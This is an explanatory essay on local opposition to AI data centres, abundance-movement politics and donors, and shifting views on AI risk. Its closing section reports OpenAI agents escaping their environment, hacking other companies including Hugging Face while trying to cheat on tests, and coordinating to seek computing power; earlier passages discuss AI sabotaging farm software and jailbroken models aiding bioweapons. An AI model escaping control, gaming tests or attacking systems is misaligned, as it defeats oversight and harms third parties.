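In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would build a supercomputer called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its models. It chose an empty Electrolux factory near neighbourhoods that already had bad air, and had the machine running in 122 days. The grid couldn't supply enough power that quickly, so xAI generated its own with gas turbines. Opponents had four chances to stop or slow the project.

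| Veto point | Who decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City and county planners | The site was already industrial, so the project needed no public vote |
| Grid power | The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, for very large customers | It approved 150 megawatts in November 2024, after the computers had started |
| Air permit | Shelby County Health Department | It approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived |
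| Clean Air Act lawsuit | A federal judge, once opponents have given 60 days' notice | The civil rights group NAACP gave notice in June 2025, two weeks before the permit |

The health department had accepted that turbines on site for less than a year were temporary and needed no permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the opponents, photographed the site from the air in spring 2025, counted 35 turbines and found that 33 were giving off heat. The center said the turbines were illegal without a permit. According to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, more than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some members of the City Council knew nothing about xAI's operations. The formal veto points all existed, but xAI had passed most of them before opponents knew what to oppose. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put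 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state regulator also treated them as temporary.

In Port Washington, Wisconsin, opponents won a public vote, but it also came too late. The developer Vantage had agreed with the city in August 2025 to build a $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Ballotpedia (2026) put the campus's electricity needs at 3.5 gigawatts, more than the two new reactors at Vogtle can produce. Opponents proposed requiring a public vote before the city creates any large tax district. In such a district, a city pays for a development's roads and pipes and recovers the money from the extra property tax.

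Business groups sued to keep the measure off the ballot. A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Voters approved the measure in April 2026 by 2,710 to 1,371. It applied to future tax districts, so the people who had organised against Vantage's campus gained a veto over later projects.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

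By November, opponents of data centres were winning almost everywhere they could force a vote. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states in the midterm elections, of which 40 went against the industry. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres from the city by 10,321 to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

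These towns are not a random sample of the country, since towns content with their data centres had no reason to vote. Most measures reach a ballot because somebody is angry enough to collect signatures, and one campaign needed signatures equal to 35% of the votes cast in the last governor's race, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. But this selection can't fully explain why data centre supporters lost 40 of 41 votes.

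States have been more hesitant. By June 2026, 14 had considered a pause on construction, according to Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a pause, for up to a year, on new data centres that need 50 megawatts or more. During the pause, the state stops carrying out environmental reviews for individual projects while officials write a single environmental impact statement covering all of them (Forkast, 2026). New York is deliberately delaying projects with the kind of review that abundance writers have long criticised for causing unintended delays.

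Polls before the election showed a more divided public, and the answers depended on the question. The New Republic collected several. A Politico poll found 37% of Americans in favour of data centres, 28% against and 28% neither. When the news site Heatmap asked in 2025 about building one nearby, 44% were in favour, fewer than would accept a gas plant or a nuclear reactor. Morning Consult asked about banning construction, and between October and November 2025 support for a ban went from two points below opposition to five points above it. By August 2026, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described opinion as largely negative in both parties.

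Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is hard to interpret because someone worried about electricity bills and someone afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. Other evidence suggests that electricity bills matter more. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* quotes a Gallup survey in which opponents' reasons included water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher bills (15%). James Pethokoukis seems to have been right that ordinary opponents are thinking about land, water and power.

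### What pro-growth writers say about them

Most pro-growth writers who discuss data centres want companies to build them and want the country to produce more power, preferably clean power, so that other users don't go short. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute blames bad policy for the backlash in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is* (2026). The economics writer Noah Smith opposes a ban on data centres in his Noahpinion article but takes the fear behind it seriously. He thinks the basic danger from AI is that people will lose a competition for scarce resources, and suggests either sharing out the income from AI or reserving enough land, water and energy for human use.

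The New Republic cites Wall Street Journal reporting that data centre developers are bidding up land prices and leaving less land for homes. The power data centres use is often not clean. Natural gas supplies more than three-quarters of the on-site generation they are now bringing online, because companies can install turbines faster than utilities can build power lines.

Others would rather avoid the subject. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the Abundance 2025 conference, recalled that when he was asked for the movement's position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." But the conference had about as many sessions on AI as on housing, and Inclusive Abundance, which coordinates the movement's organisations, lists AI as one of its five main policy areas. That makes his answer harder to defend than it would be for a group that only wanted to reform zoning.

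The New Republic's article argues that the data centre boom undermines the whole case against veto points. Abundance writers say the country can't build, yet companies are building data centres quickly, often against the neighbours' wishes. In its view, the public meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits that abundance writers complain about are how communities defend themselves. It cites Memphis as an example of what happens when a company gets round them.

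The speed of the data centre boom is only weak evidence against the abundance movement's claim that local vetoes slow building. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Until March 2025 its zoning let developers build them "by right", without individual approval, but its elected supervisors will now decide on new projects one by one. Reason magazine reports that the county's data centre space more than doubled between 2016 and 2020 and more than doubled again by 2025, to nearly 50 million square feet. Scott Wiener's housing laws are meant to make homes similarly easy to build. If data centres go up quickly where neighbours have few vetoes and apartment blocks go up slowly where they have many, the abundance writers are right that vetoes slow building.

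The argument from Memphis is better. Will Rinehart's distinction between rules of conduct and veto points answers part of it, because the turbines' exhaust did the harm. A strict limit on exhaust, enforced from the first day, would have protected the neighbours without giving anybody a general power to refuse the building. But nobody can enforce a limit on turbines they don't know about, and in Memphis the officials who knew had promised to keep quiet. A public hearing forces a company to reveal its plans even if nobody at the hearing can reject them. Abundance writers who want fewer hearings for data centres need another way to make those plans public, and banning secrecy agreements between companies and local officials would be an easy place to start.

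### Whether the election ended the abundance agenda

A week after the midterms, Christian Britschgi, who covers housing for Reason, asked whether they had killed the abundance agenda. He likes the policies, but Klein and Thompson's book also presented them as a way for Democrats to win elections, and he thought the results had dealt that idea "a fatal blow". The cost of living was among voters' main concerns, yet they rejected ballot measures in the spirit of abundance and gave Democrats a historic victory. He argued that restrictions survive because particular groups want them, while few people vote on zoning. He added that cheaper housing arrives too late to help whoever made it possible.

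Some in the movement had tried to answer this before the election. The Abundant Future's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* reports that seven of the ten cost-of-living messages it covers scored in the top tenth of all the messages the research firm Blue Rose had ever tested. This shows that people like to hear about lower prices, which Britschgi doesn't dispute, but not that they will accept the new building that lowers them.

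Congress soon complicated his verdict by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33, the House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later. The act speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Data centres are not its main subject, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them.

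The movement's largest legislative success came within a month of its supposed death. But most House Democrats voted against the act, and Blum reports that any version of it was less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January. Outgoing legislators passed it after the election, which fits Britschgi's view that abundance is good policy with little voter support.

Critics on the left see the act as a victory for their opponents. Regunberg (2026) argues in *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* (The New Republic) that the act will gut the main environmental laws and that it reveals abundance as a right-wing project. Yet clean energy companies and labour unions supported the act, and 15 Democratic senators voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer.

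Public anger also led to a provision in the act that directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Senator Martin Heinrich's office expects this to cost the data centres about $55 billion over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. But the act mainly changes federal approvals, while the November measures concerned local ones, so a town can still refuse a data centre even if the act makes its power line easier to build.

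### Local vetoes as a brake on AI

Some people who fear AI see all this as an opportunity. A LessWrong post from June 2026, *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, argues that the public is already furious about data centres and that AI safety advocates should join in instead of promoting technical regulation. Its writer doesn't think a moratorium is good policy but could tolerate parts of one in exchange for influence over it. The writer imagines asking a relative who is a county commissioner to add a clause to a data centre ban that forbids companies to ship untested models to the county. The clause would probably fail in court, but people would start to wonder what an untested model was.

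Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national version in March. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026) would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, and its findings begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. *Pausing isn't policy*, published in Asterisk, accepted that Sanders was sincere about the danger but opposed the moratorium as a way of dealing with it. When a reader objected that the article had ignored the bill's text, the writer replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity, the environment and jobs. Brad Carson, who runs the AI safety group Public First Action, used the bill as a threat, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House couldn't get the limited rules it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

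Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that monitors the executive branch, thinks AI safety advocates are too fussy about policy. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser 2026), published on 25 November, he points out that many of them say AI might kill everybody. People in that kind of danger accept crude remedies. Cancer patients take chemotherapy although it destroys their white blood cells, and in 1812 the Russians burned their own crops to starve Napoleon's army. Hauser argues that if advocates believed their own warnings, they would compromise on their preferred policies.

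This is a fair challenge to anybody who rejects a data centre ban because it would slow growth. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility can't treat slower growth as decisive, and Charles Jones has calculated how much growth a small reduction in that risk would be worth. But burning the crops, one of Hauser's examples, worked because Napoleon's army couldn't get food anywhere else. His case is weaker for data centres because an AI company that loses one site can look for another.

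Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI and also writes against exaggerated claims about data centres, says companies rarely fight local opponents and simply go to a county that wants them. He cites Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. That figure can't apply to every state, because fifty such delays would add up to three weeks at most, which seems far too little for a year without any new data centres in the country. A ban in Texas or Virginia would presumably cause a longer delay, but even ten times the estimate is only a few days.

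In a Carnegie Endowment model (2026), the time a data centre takes to get power affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. Local opposition therefore hurts companies by delaying them. For the same reason, they will leave for any place that can connect them to power sooner, including another country, where American safety laws wouldn't reach them.

Masley also objects that local bans affect the wrong data centres. Companies do their most advanced training at perhaps a dozen large campuses, and he knows of no local ban that has stopped one. Bans mostly affect the data centres that answer customers' requests, so they would make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most capable models kept improving. The division between the two kinds of data centre is less clear than it was, because the automated research that worries Kelsey Piper involves running models as well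 as training them. A shortage of computing could slow that research, but only if companies cut their own use before their customers'.

Small data centres are also harder to monitor. Rules that depend on knowing where companies train models, such as licences for training runs or Vitalik Buterin's emergency brake on chips, would be easier to enforce at a few huge campuses than at hundreds of scattered buildings. Opposition to the largest sites gives companies a reason to build many smaller ones instead.

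Supporters of the vetoes could reply that the point is to put pressure on companies rather than to slow AI directly. Companies that fear a wave of bans may accept strict safety laws to stop it, and Carson's remark about Sanders relies on this. The permitting act suggests that the pressure works, but also that politicians respond to the complaint they hear. Voters complained about their bills, and Congress made data centres pay for the grid but didn't require anybody to test a model. Masley fears a worse result, in which a politician who supported a moratorium gets credit for being tough on AI and sees no need to regulate the models themselves.

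He concedes he could be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium, which would leave companies nowhere in the country to move, and if export controls were strict enough to keep China from catching up. Otherwise, a local veto would matter only if it blocked one of the dozen campuses where companies train their best models, and most of those are far from anyone who would object. Masley names Colossus as the exception, but Memphis did not stop it.

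## Funders, think tanks and the charge of serving an industry

Left-wing critics say the abundance movement is interested in data centres because technology billionaires fund it. Some opponents of AI regulation similarly describe the fear of AI as a campaign paid for by rich effective altruists. One foundation is a leading funder of both movements, which complicates both explanations.

### One foundation, two causes

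The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both AI safety work and pro-housing campaigns for about a decade. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) counted almost $27 million in grants for housing reform since 2015 and more than $20 million for faster scientific and technological progress since 2021. One grantee helped pass New York's "City of Yes", a zoning reform that city planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years.

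Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, and Otis Reid announced that it would nearly triple this support, spending at least $120 million over three years. The New Republic reported that half of the money came from Patrick Collison, but the announcement doesn't support this. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it. Berger and Reid thanked Collison for a contribution without giving its size. He was one of several donors who provided the other half, so he probably gave less than $60 million. The fund's largest known backers are therefore the couple behind Good Ventures, who have also paid for much of the work on AI risk.

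Berger and Reid argue that even well-intentioned regulation creates artificial scarcity, but they don't discuss AI. The foundation ran its abundance and AI programmes in separate departments, so it could support both without deciding whether an AI safety law is one of the constraints it wants to remove. Coefficient Giving now describes the fund's work as housing, innovation, energy, clinical trials, better government and the abundance and progress movements, and lists no AI programme. But Good Ventures records a $100,000 grant from the fund for the Roots of Progress Institute's 2025 conference, which had AI as one of its four themes.

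The foundation's AI grants can be much larger. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. That is more than half of what the abundance fund planned to spend in a year.

### Seven organisations and their donors

The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank that published a plan for an "abundance faction" in 2024, maintains a public list of everyone who gives it $10,000 or more and updates it monthly. The July list includes seven anonymous grants worth about $3.2 million in total, but the center says it knows and vets the donors. The Institute for Progress names four foundations as funders and refuses money from companies. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts money from dozens of companies, some of them fierce rivals. Tani (2025) reported in *The left gets a new publication* that the magazine The Argument raised about $4 million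 from investors. Inclusive Abundance had revenue of $1.7 million in 2024 and doesn't identify its funders, according to Impala's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Inc*.

| Organisation | Known funders | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Coefficient Giving, Arnold Ventures, the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations | Wants government to build defences and pay for safety research |
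| Roots of Progress Institute | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund, Emergent Ventures | Its founder, Jason Crawford, wants testing and monitoring but no licences |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Stand Together Trust, a16z, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Leaves staff to disagree |
| Abundance Institute | The Koch network | Opposes most new AI rules |
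| Niskanen Center | Arnold Ventures and the Hewlett, MacArthur and Quadrivium foundations, among others | Labels no grant for AI |
| Inclusive Abundance | Not public | Makes AI one of five core areas |
| The Argument | Arnold Ventures, Coefficient Giving, Patrick Collison, Emergent Ventures | Covers the governance of AI, and one of its writers, Kelsey Piper, wants to regulate the leading companies |

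The Institute for Progress has had effective altruist money from the start. By July 2022 it had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $480,000 from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*. Open Philanthropy later added $9.3 million over three years. The institute picks its subjects by asking whether they are important, tractable and neglected, the test effective altruists use. Its outside fellows include the economist Charles Jones and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and later founded the audit institute AVERI. Despite these ties, it has not become a campaigner for AI safety laws, and most of its work is on immigration, science funding, biotechnology and infrastructure.

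Crawford's nonprofit has taken money from the same circle. EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among the nonprofit's donors. Both funds exist largely to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as human extinction. The page also lists Cowen's Emergent Ventures as a donor.

LittleSis, a database that volunteers help compile, calls the Abundance Institute "Koch-backed" in its entry *Neil Chilson*. The entry links Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, to Stand Together Trust, which makes grants for the network of the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch. The institute's chief executive, Christopher Koopman, told the University of Utah that "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet." This is again the argument about unseen losses, which is a fair reason to worry about regulation, but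 lighter AI rules would also benefit some very large companies that already exist.

### The charge from the left

Critics on the left begin with the donors. John Arnold, whose Arnold Ventures funds four of the seven organisations in the table, made his fortune trading energy and now sits on the board of Meta, where he advises on power for data centres. The New Republic also points out that the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that a16z, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI help fund, sponsored the Abundance 2025 conference. The Revolving Door Project also cites Next American Era, a new group that shares the movement's principles and is headed by Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle.

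The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026) uses leaked fundraising documents to describe a pitch to donors by Zack Rosen, who founded California YIMBY and the Abundance Network. According to the pitch, abundance groups had $260 million a year behind them: $120 million from Arnold, $100 million from the former Microsoft chief Steve Ballmer and $40 million from Moskovitz. Rosen replied that this was an estimate, that the figure for Arnold was wrong and that actual grants were probably nearer $40 million. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who wrote the article, works at the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against the movement, but Rosen confirmed that the documents were real. The documents list four technology founders, including Moskovitz, Collison and Mark Zuckerberg, as providing over 80% of California YIMBY's money.

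So technology money pays for much of the movement. It is less clear that the donors gave it to help AI. Open Philanthropy was funding housing campaigns seven years before ChatGPT, and founders whose staff can't afford to live in San Francisco have an ordinary reason to want more homes there. None of Arnold's grants to the Niskanen Center is labeled for AI or energy. Most pay for work on criminal justice, social policy and the competence of government.

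The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a better version of the charge because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. It called the abundance agenda a "very convenient tool" for AI companies that want more energy. If the movement persuades the public that permits for power lines take too long, data centre owners gain along with everybody else who needs electricity, whether or not they funded the movement. AI Now thinks abundance writers should object to this, because data centres use clean power that could have replaced fossil fuels. Inclusive Abundance was friendlier to the industry in its report on the movement, urging AI and energy experts to work together to meet the industry's demand. The report left out public transport, one of the movement's favourite subjects, but the group promised to include it in the next edition.

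However, AI companies want two kinds of help from government, and the critics tend to confuse them. The companies want to build faster, which nearly every abundance group supports for its own reasons. Some also want fewer rules about the models themselves. Of the seven organisations, only the Abundance Institute campaigns steadily for fewer rules, and it urged the White House to override every state AI law by executive order. Thompson and Piper want faster building and stricter AI rules. The critics don't oppose AI safety either. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, wants AI safety advocates to fight harder.

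### The charge from the other side

Some evidence also supports the claim that AI safety is a bought campaign. In 2022 Open Philanthropy in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has paid the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. If safety laws hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, both men could profit from paying to spread fear of AI. But both were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and the laws they support would apply to Anthropic as well.

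The accusation spread quickly in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a thread that drew 173 million views. Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading it in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic. Using AI tools, Johnston collected over 10,000 posts from X (formerly Twitter), picked out dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised the testing group METR. All nine became much more common straight after the resignation.

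Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups close to the AI industry or the White House. They included a16z and two political groups that share its dislike of regulation, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Johnston also found active critics with no known industry ties, and a few people on the left who dismiss talk of AI danger as company hype.

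Like the people he accuses, Johnston has an interest in the outcome. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He searched for posts that made these attacks, so his data can show who made them most often but not whether anybody coordinated or paid for them. He suspects an organised push, but admits that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve the same suspicion.

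### Campaign spending in 2026

According to Gage, super PACs that focus on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the safety network. Opponents of regulation are right that an AI company paid for much of the safety campaign, but the money on their own side came largely from people with AI investments.

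The $44.4 million includes spending by populist groups, whose donors include teachers' unions and technology workers. These groups are motivated mainly by objections to the people who control AI, not by fear of superintelligence. All ten candidates they campaigned against in the general election lost. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the spending may have made little difference. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

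Gage names no abundance or progress organisation among the spenders on either side. The clearest overlap was in San Francisco, where the Public First network backed Scott Wiener. According to documents published by The American Prospect, the Abundance Network built its operation in the city with Wiener's political team, and five of its six key staff had worked for him or in his circle. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and the largest donor to the network's campaign arm, also funds a super PAC allied with the safety side. These ties do not show that the movement had picked a side, because they involve one candidate whom abundance supporters already liked for his housing laws and one donor with wide interests.

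### Same donors, different opinions

Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball both work at the Foundation for American Innovation but disagree about the danger from superintelligence, which suggests that donors don't decide what people at these organisations believe. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $552,500 for research and advocacy meant to make AI safer. Its supporters also include Stand Together Trust and a16z, whose founders put $50 million into the campaign against strict AI rules. The think tank says that it generally takes no position as an institution and that its staff may disagree in public. Before joining, Ball helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan and was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation, according to DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025).

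Cowen thinks people should go ahead with AI, yet his Emergent Ventures, along with Collison, helped fund The Argument, the magazine that published Piper's call for regulation. Coefficient Giving supports Crawford, who rejects the licences for training runs that some people in AI safety want. The MacArthur Foundation, which gave the Niskanen Center $1 million for general costs, also belongs to Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of ten foundations that wants workers and communities to have more say over AI. That aim is much closer to the left critics' concerns than to the industry's.

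These cases show that donors don't simply dictate opinions, but they can still have influence by choosing whom to support, usually people they already find sensible. A think tank that wants money from both a16z and Coefficient Giving has a reason to avoid demanding either a ban on superintelligence or the repeal of every AI law. Hammond and Ball both accept disclosure rules for the largest developers, which few of their employer's donors would find intolerable. Opinion about AI rules is more uniform at the Abundance Institute, whose known support comes from a network that has long opposed regulation.

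Open Philanthropy later gave the Foundation for American Innovation another $423,500 for work on AI safety and called it an "exit grant". When a funder that worries about AI withdraws, the remaining donors matter more, and at this think tank they include several of the companies that AI safety laws would regulate.

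## How writers' positions moved from 2023 to 2026

Dated articles are better evidence than funding of why a writer changes position, because they show what the writer thought before and after an event. Funding can't explain a change that happens while the donors stay the same. Noah Smith, the economics writer who opposes a ban on data centres, has changed his mind about AI more than most pro-growth writers and has said plainly what he got wrong.

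### Noah Smith changes his mind

Smith took up the question in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only produced text in response to what somebody typed. Smith listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and looked for a way a chatbot could cause each one. He thought nobody sensible would let a chatbot's answer launch missiles. A terrorist who asked for help with a weapon would get only what was already on the web, possibly with mistakes that could kill him. If a chatbot could talk somebody into releasing a germ, a human fanatic would eventually do the same. Smith therefore wanted governments to secure their most dangerous weapons and leave AI alone.

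Smith also discussed a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky had partly sketched, in which AI systems steal money from a bank, pose as researchers to order a biological agent from a laboratory, and pay somebody to release it. He replied that language models could do hardly any of this. A reader objected that few people in AI safety expected the chatbots of 2023 to kill anybody, and that they worried about what chatbots would lead to.

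By December 2025 Smith was writing about superintelligence itself. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith 2025), he said he was "not very afraid" that it would destroy humanity. He knew of no law of nature that ruled this out, but he argued that if people had feared every new technology that much, they would still be hunter-gatherers. He thought a system able to run the whole physical economy would see that it did better by cooperating with people than by killing them, since cleverer people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. That pattern has large exceptions. Smith himself later compared the way AI might take the planet from people to what European settlers, the richer society, did to Native Americans.

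Early in 2026 Noah Smith became much more worried about AI, for a reason that had little to do with superintelligence. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he admitted that in 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, which he called "a big miss". A model that can learn English can learn to program, and programming is easier to learn because the computer shows whether a program works. A model that can write and run programs can send orders, move money and break into other computers.

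He kept this separate from his fear that something more intelligent would one day replace people in charge of the world. He had always expected that, and said he had recently described it gloomily because his rabbit was ill. His view of catastrophe had changed, and he ranked three ways it could happen.

Smith worried least about a robot uprising, because machines would first have to control their own mines, chip factories and robot plants, and robots are still too crude. He worried more about farming. Tractors and harvesters run on software that AI will soon write, and people may forget how to repair it. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, developers who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who coded by hand. If AI systems sabotaged the software or stopped maintaining it, people could starve within weeks. Smith took some comfort from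 the number of competing AI companies, since people could ask another company's AI to repair the damage.

Smith most feared that someone would remove the safeguards from a capable model and tell it to design deadly viruses and get laboratories to make them. Smith, who noted that he is not a biologist, cited a test of practical laboratory problems on which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, though, and according to the answer Smith got from GPT-5.2, designers would still need experiments to find out whether a new virus worked.

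This is close to the story Smith had dismissed three years earlier, except that a human terrorist now gives the orders. On the podcast Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira asked him whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for expecting AI that could act on its own. Smith said he thought less of Yudkowsky than before (Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*). He thinks Yudkowsky's followers have talked about superintelligence for so long that officials in Washington no longer listen to anyone who warns about AI. He may be right about their tactics, but Yudkowsky still saw earlier than Smith did what AI would be able to do.

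### Smith's ten percent

In Shapira's interview, Smith also explained why he now put the danger from AI at about 10%, mostly from engineered viruses. He had previously put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 0.1%, and the chance that it would bring down civilisation at perhaps 1%. When he asked the best AI models for their estimates, they started at around 1.5% and rose to 10% as he raised objections, but went no higher. He also recalled a 2023 study in which AI forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and concluded that people should act as if the second group was right.

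A chatbot giving in to a persistent user is little evidence about viruses, and Smith told Shapira that the models probably had large gaps in their knowledge of biology. His 10% estimate mostly reflects how worried he is. Similar figures led Tyler Cowen to ask for a published model in 2023.

Smith's argument for changing his position is stronger than the number he gave. He had imagined that AI would develop a will of its own as it became more capable, so a dangerous system would also be intelligent enough to see the point of peace. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, changed his mind because they were growing more powerful and working alone for longer while still doing what people told them to do. He compared them to a genie, and thought "a genie is more dangerous than a god" because it would obey a murderer as readily as anyone else.

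He reported that the economist Charles Jones had reached a similar view. Jones used to expect AI's greatest benefits and dangers to arrive together, but now expected the dangers first. If Jones is right, the case for a gamble in his own model is weaker, because the model assumes that growth and danger arrive together. People would have to survive the risk before they received any of the wealth or longer lives that are supposed to justify it.

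Smith also told Shapira that he felt safer whenever an AI agent disobeyed, because an agent that doesn't always follow orders might refuse a terrorist's, and because people rarely act on a danger until they have seen a small version of it. American officials, for example, paid little attention to who bought large amounts of fertiliser until Timothy McVeigh used it in the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Smith therefore doubted that warnings about superintelligence could frighten politicians, and advised people in AI safety to start by warning about bioterrorism.

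### Klein and Yglesias

Ezra Klein was worried about AI in March 2023, the same month Smith was telling readers to relax. In his New York Times column of 12 March, Klein said he had talked regularly with people who build AI since moving to the San Francisco area in 2018, and he couldn't understand why they kept building it. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly bad. He concluded that society would have to adapt to AI much faster or agree on an enforceable slowdown, and that even both might not be enough.

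A month later, he wrote that many of the engineers he met wanted the government to regulate them, especially if it slowed them down. His own priorities were research into how AI systems reach their answers, better security, outside tests and audits, legal liability, and rules to stop AI from manipulating people by seeming human. In December 2026, Congress was considering bills that included audits and liability.

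Klein had treated an AI slowdown as a serious option before he wrote *Abundance*, so his concern about AI did not begin as doubt about the abundance movement. He still wrote hopefully about the technology in the book, which opens with a picture of 2050 that includes a shorter working week, thanks partly to AI. Two weeks before the book came out in March 2025, he told his podcast listeners that people from AI companies and the government kept telling him AI as capable as a human was only a few years away. That October he interviewed Yudkowsky, whose book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had come out a month earlier.

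Matthew Yglesias's concern began earlier still, around the time he had Kelsey Piper on his podcast in March 2021. Soon afterwards he talked to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who was turning his attention to AI. Yglesias had known Karnofsky for years and took him seriously. He then wrote about AI now and then but resisted letting it take over his newsletter.

### What happened in September 2026

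The events of that month began inside OpenAI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the sequence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post about the book. In May, some of OpenAI's AI agents got out of the environment they were supposed to work in and reached the internet. Their activity online grew in June, and in July they began breaking into other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July. In August, outside investigators showed that the incident was much worse than OpenAI had first suggested.

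The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on tests, and nobody had told them to carry out the attack. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how they coordinated through tens of thousands of messages. Groups of agents appointed leaders, argued with one another and looked for more computing power. Much is known about what they did because of these messages and because they often wrote out their reasoning.

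On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed in public that AI could kill everybody and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He said the company was doing its best but didn't yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

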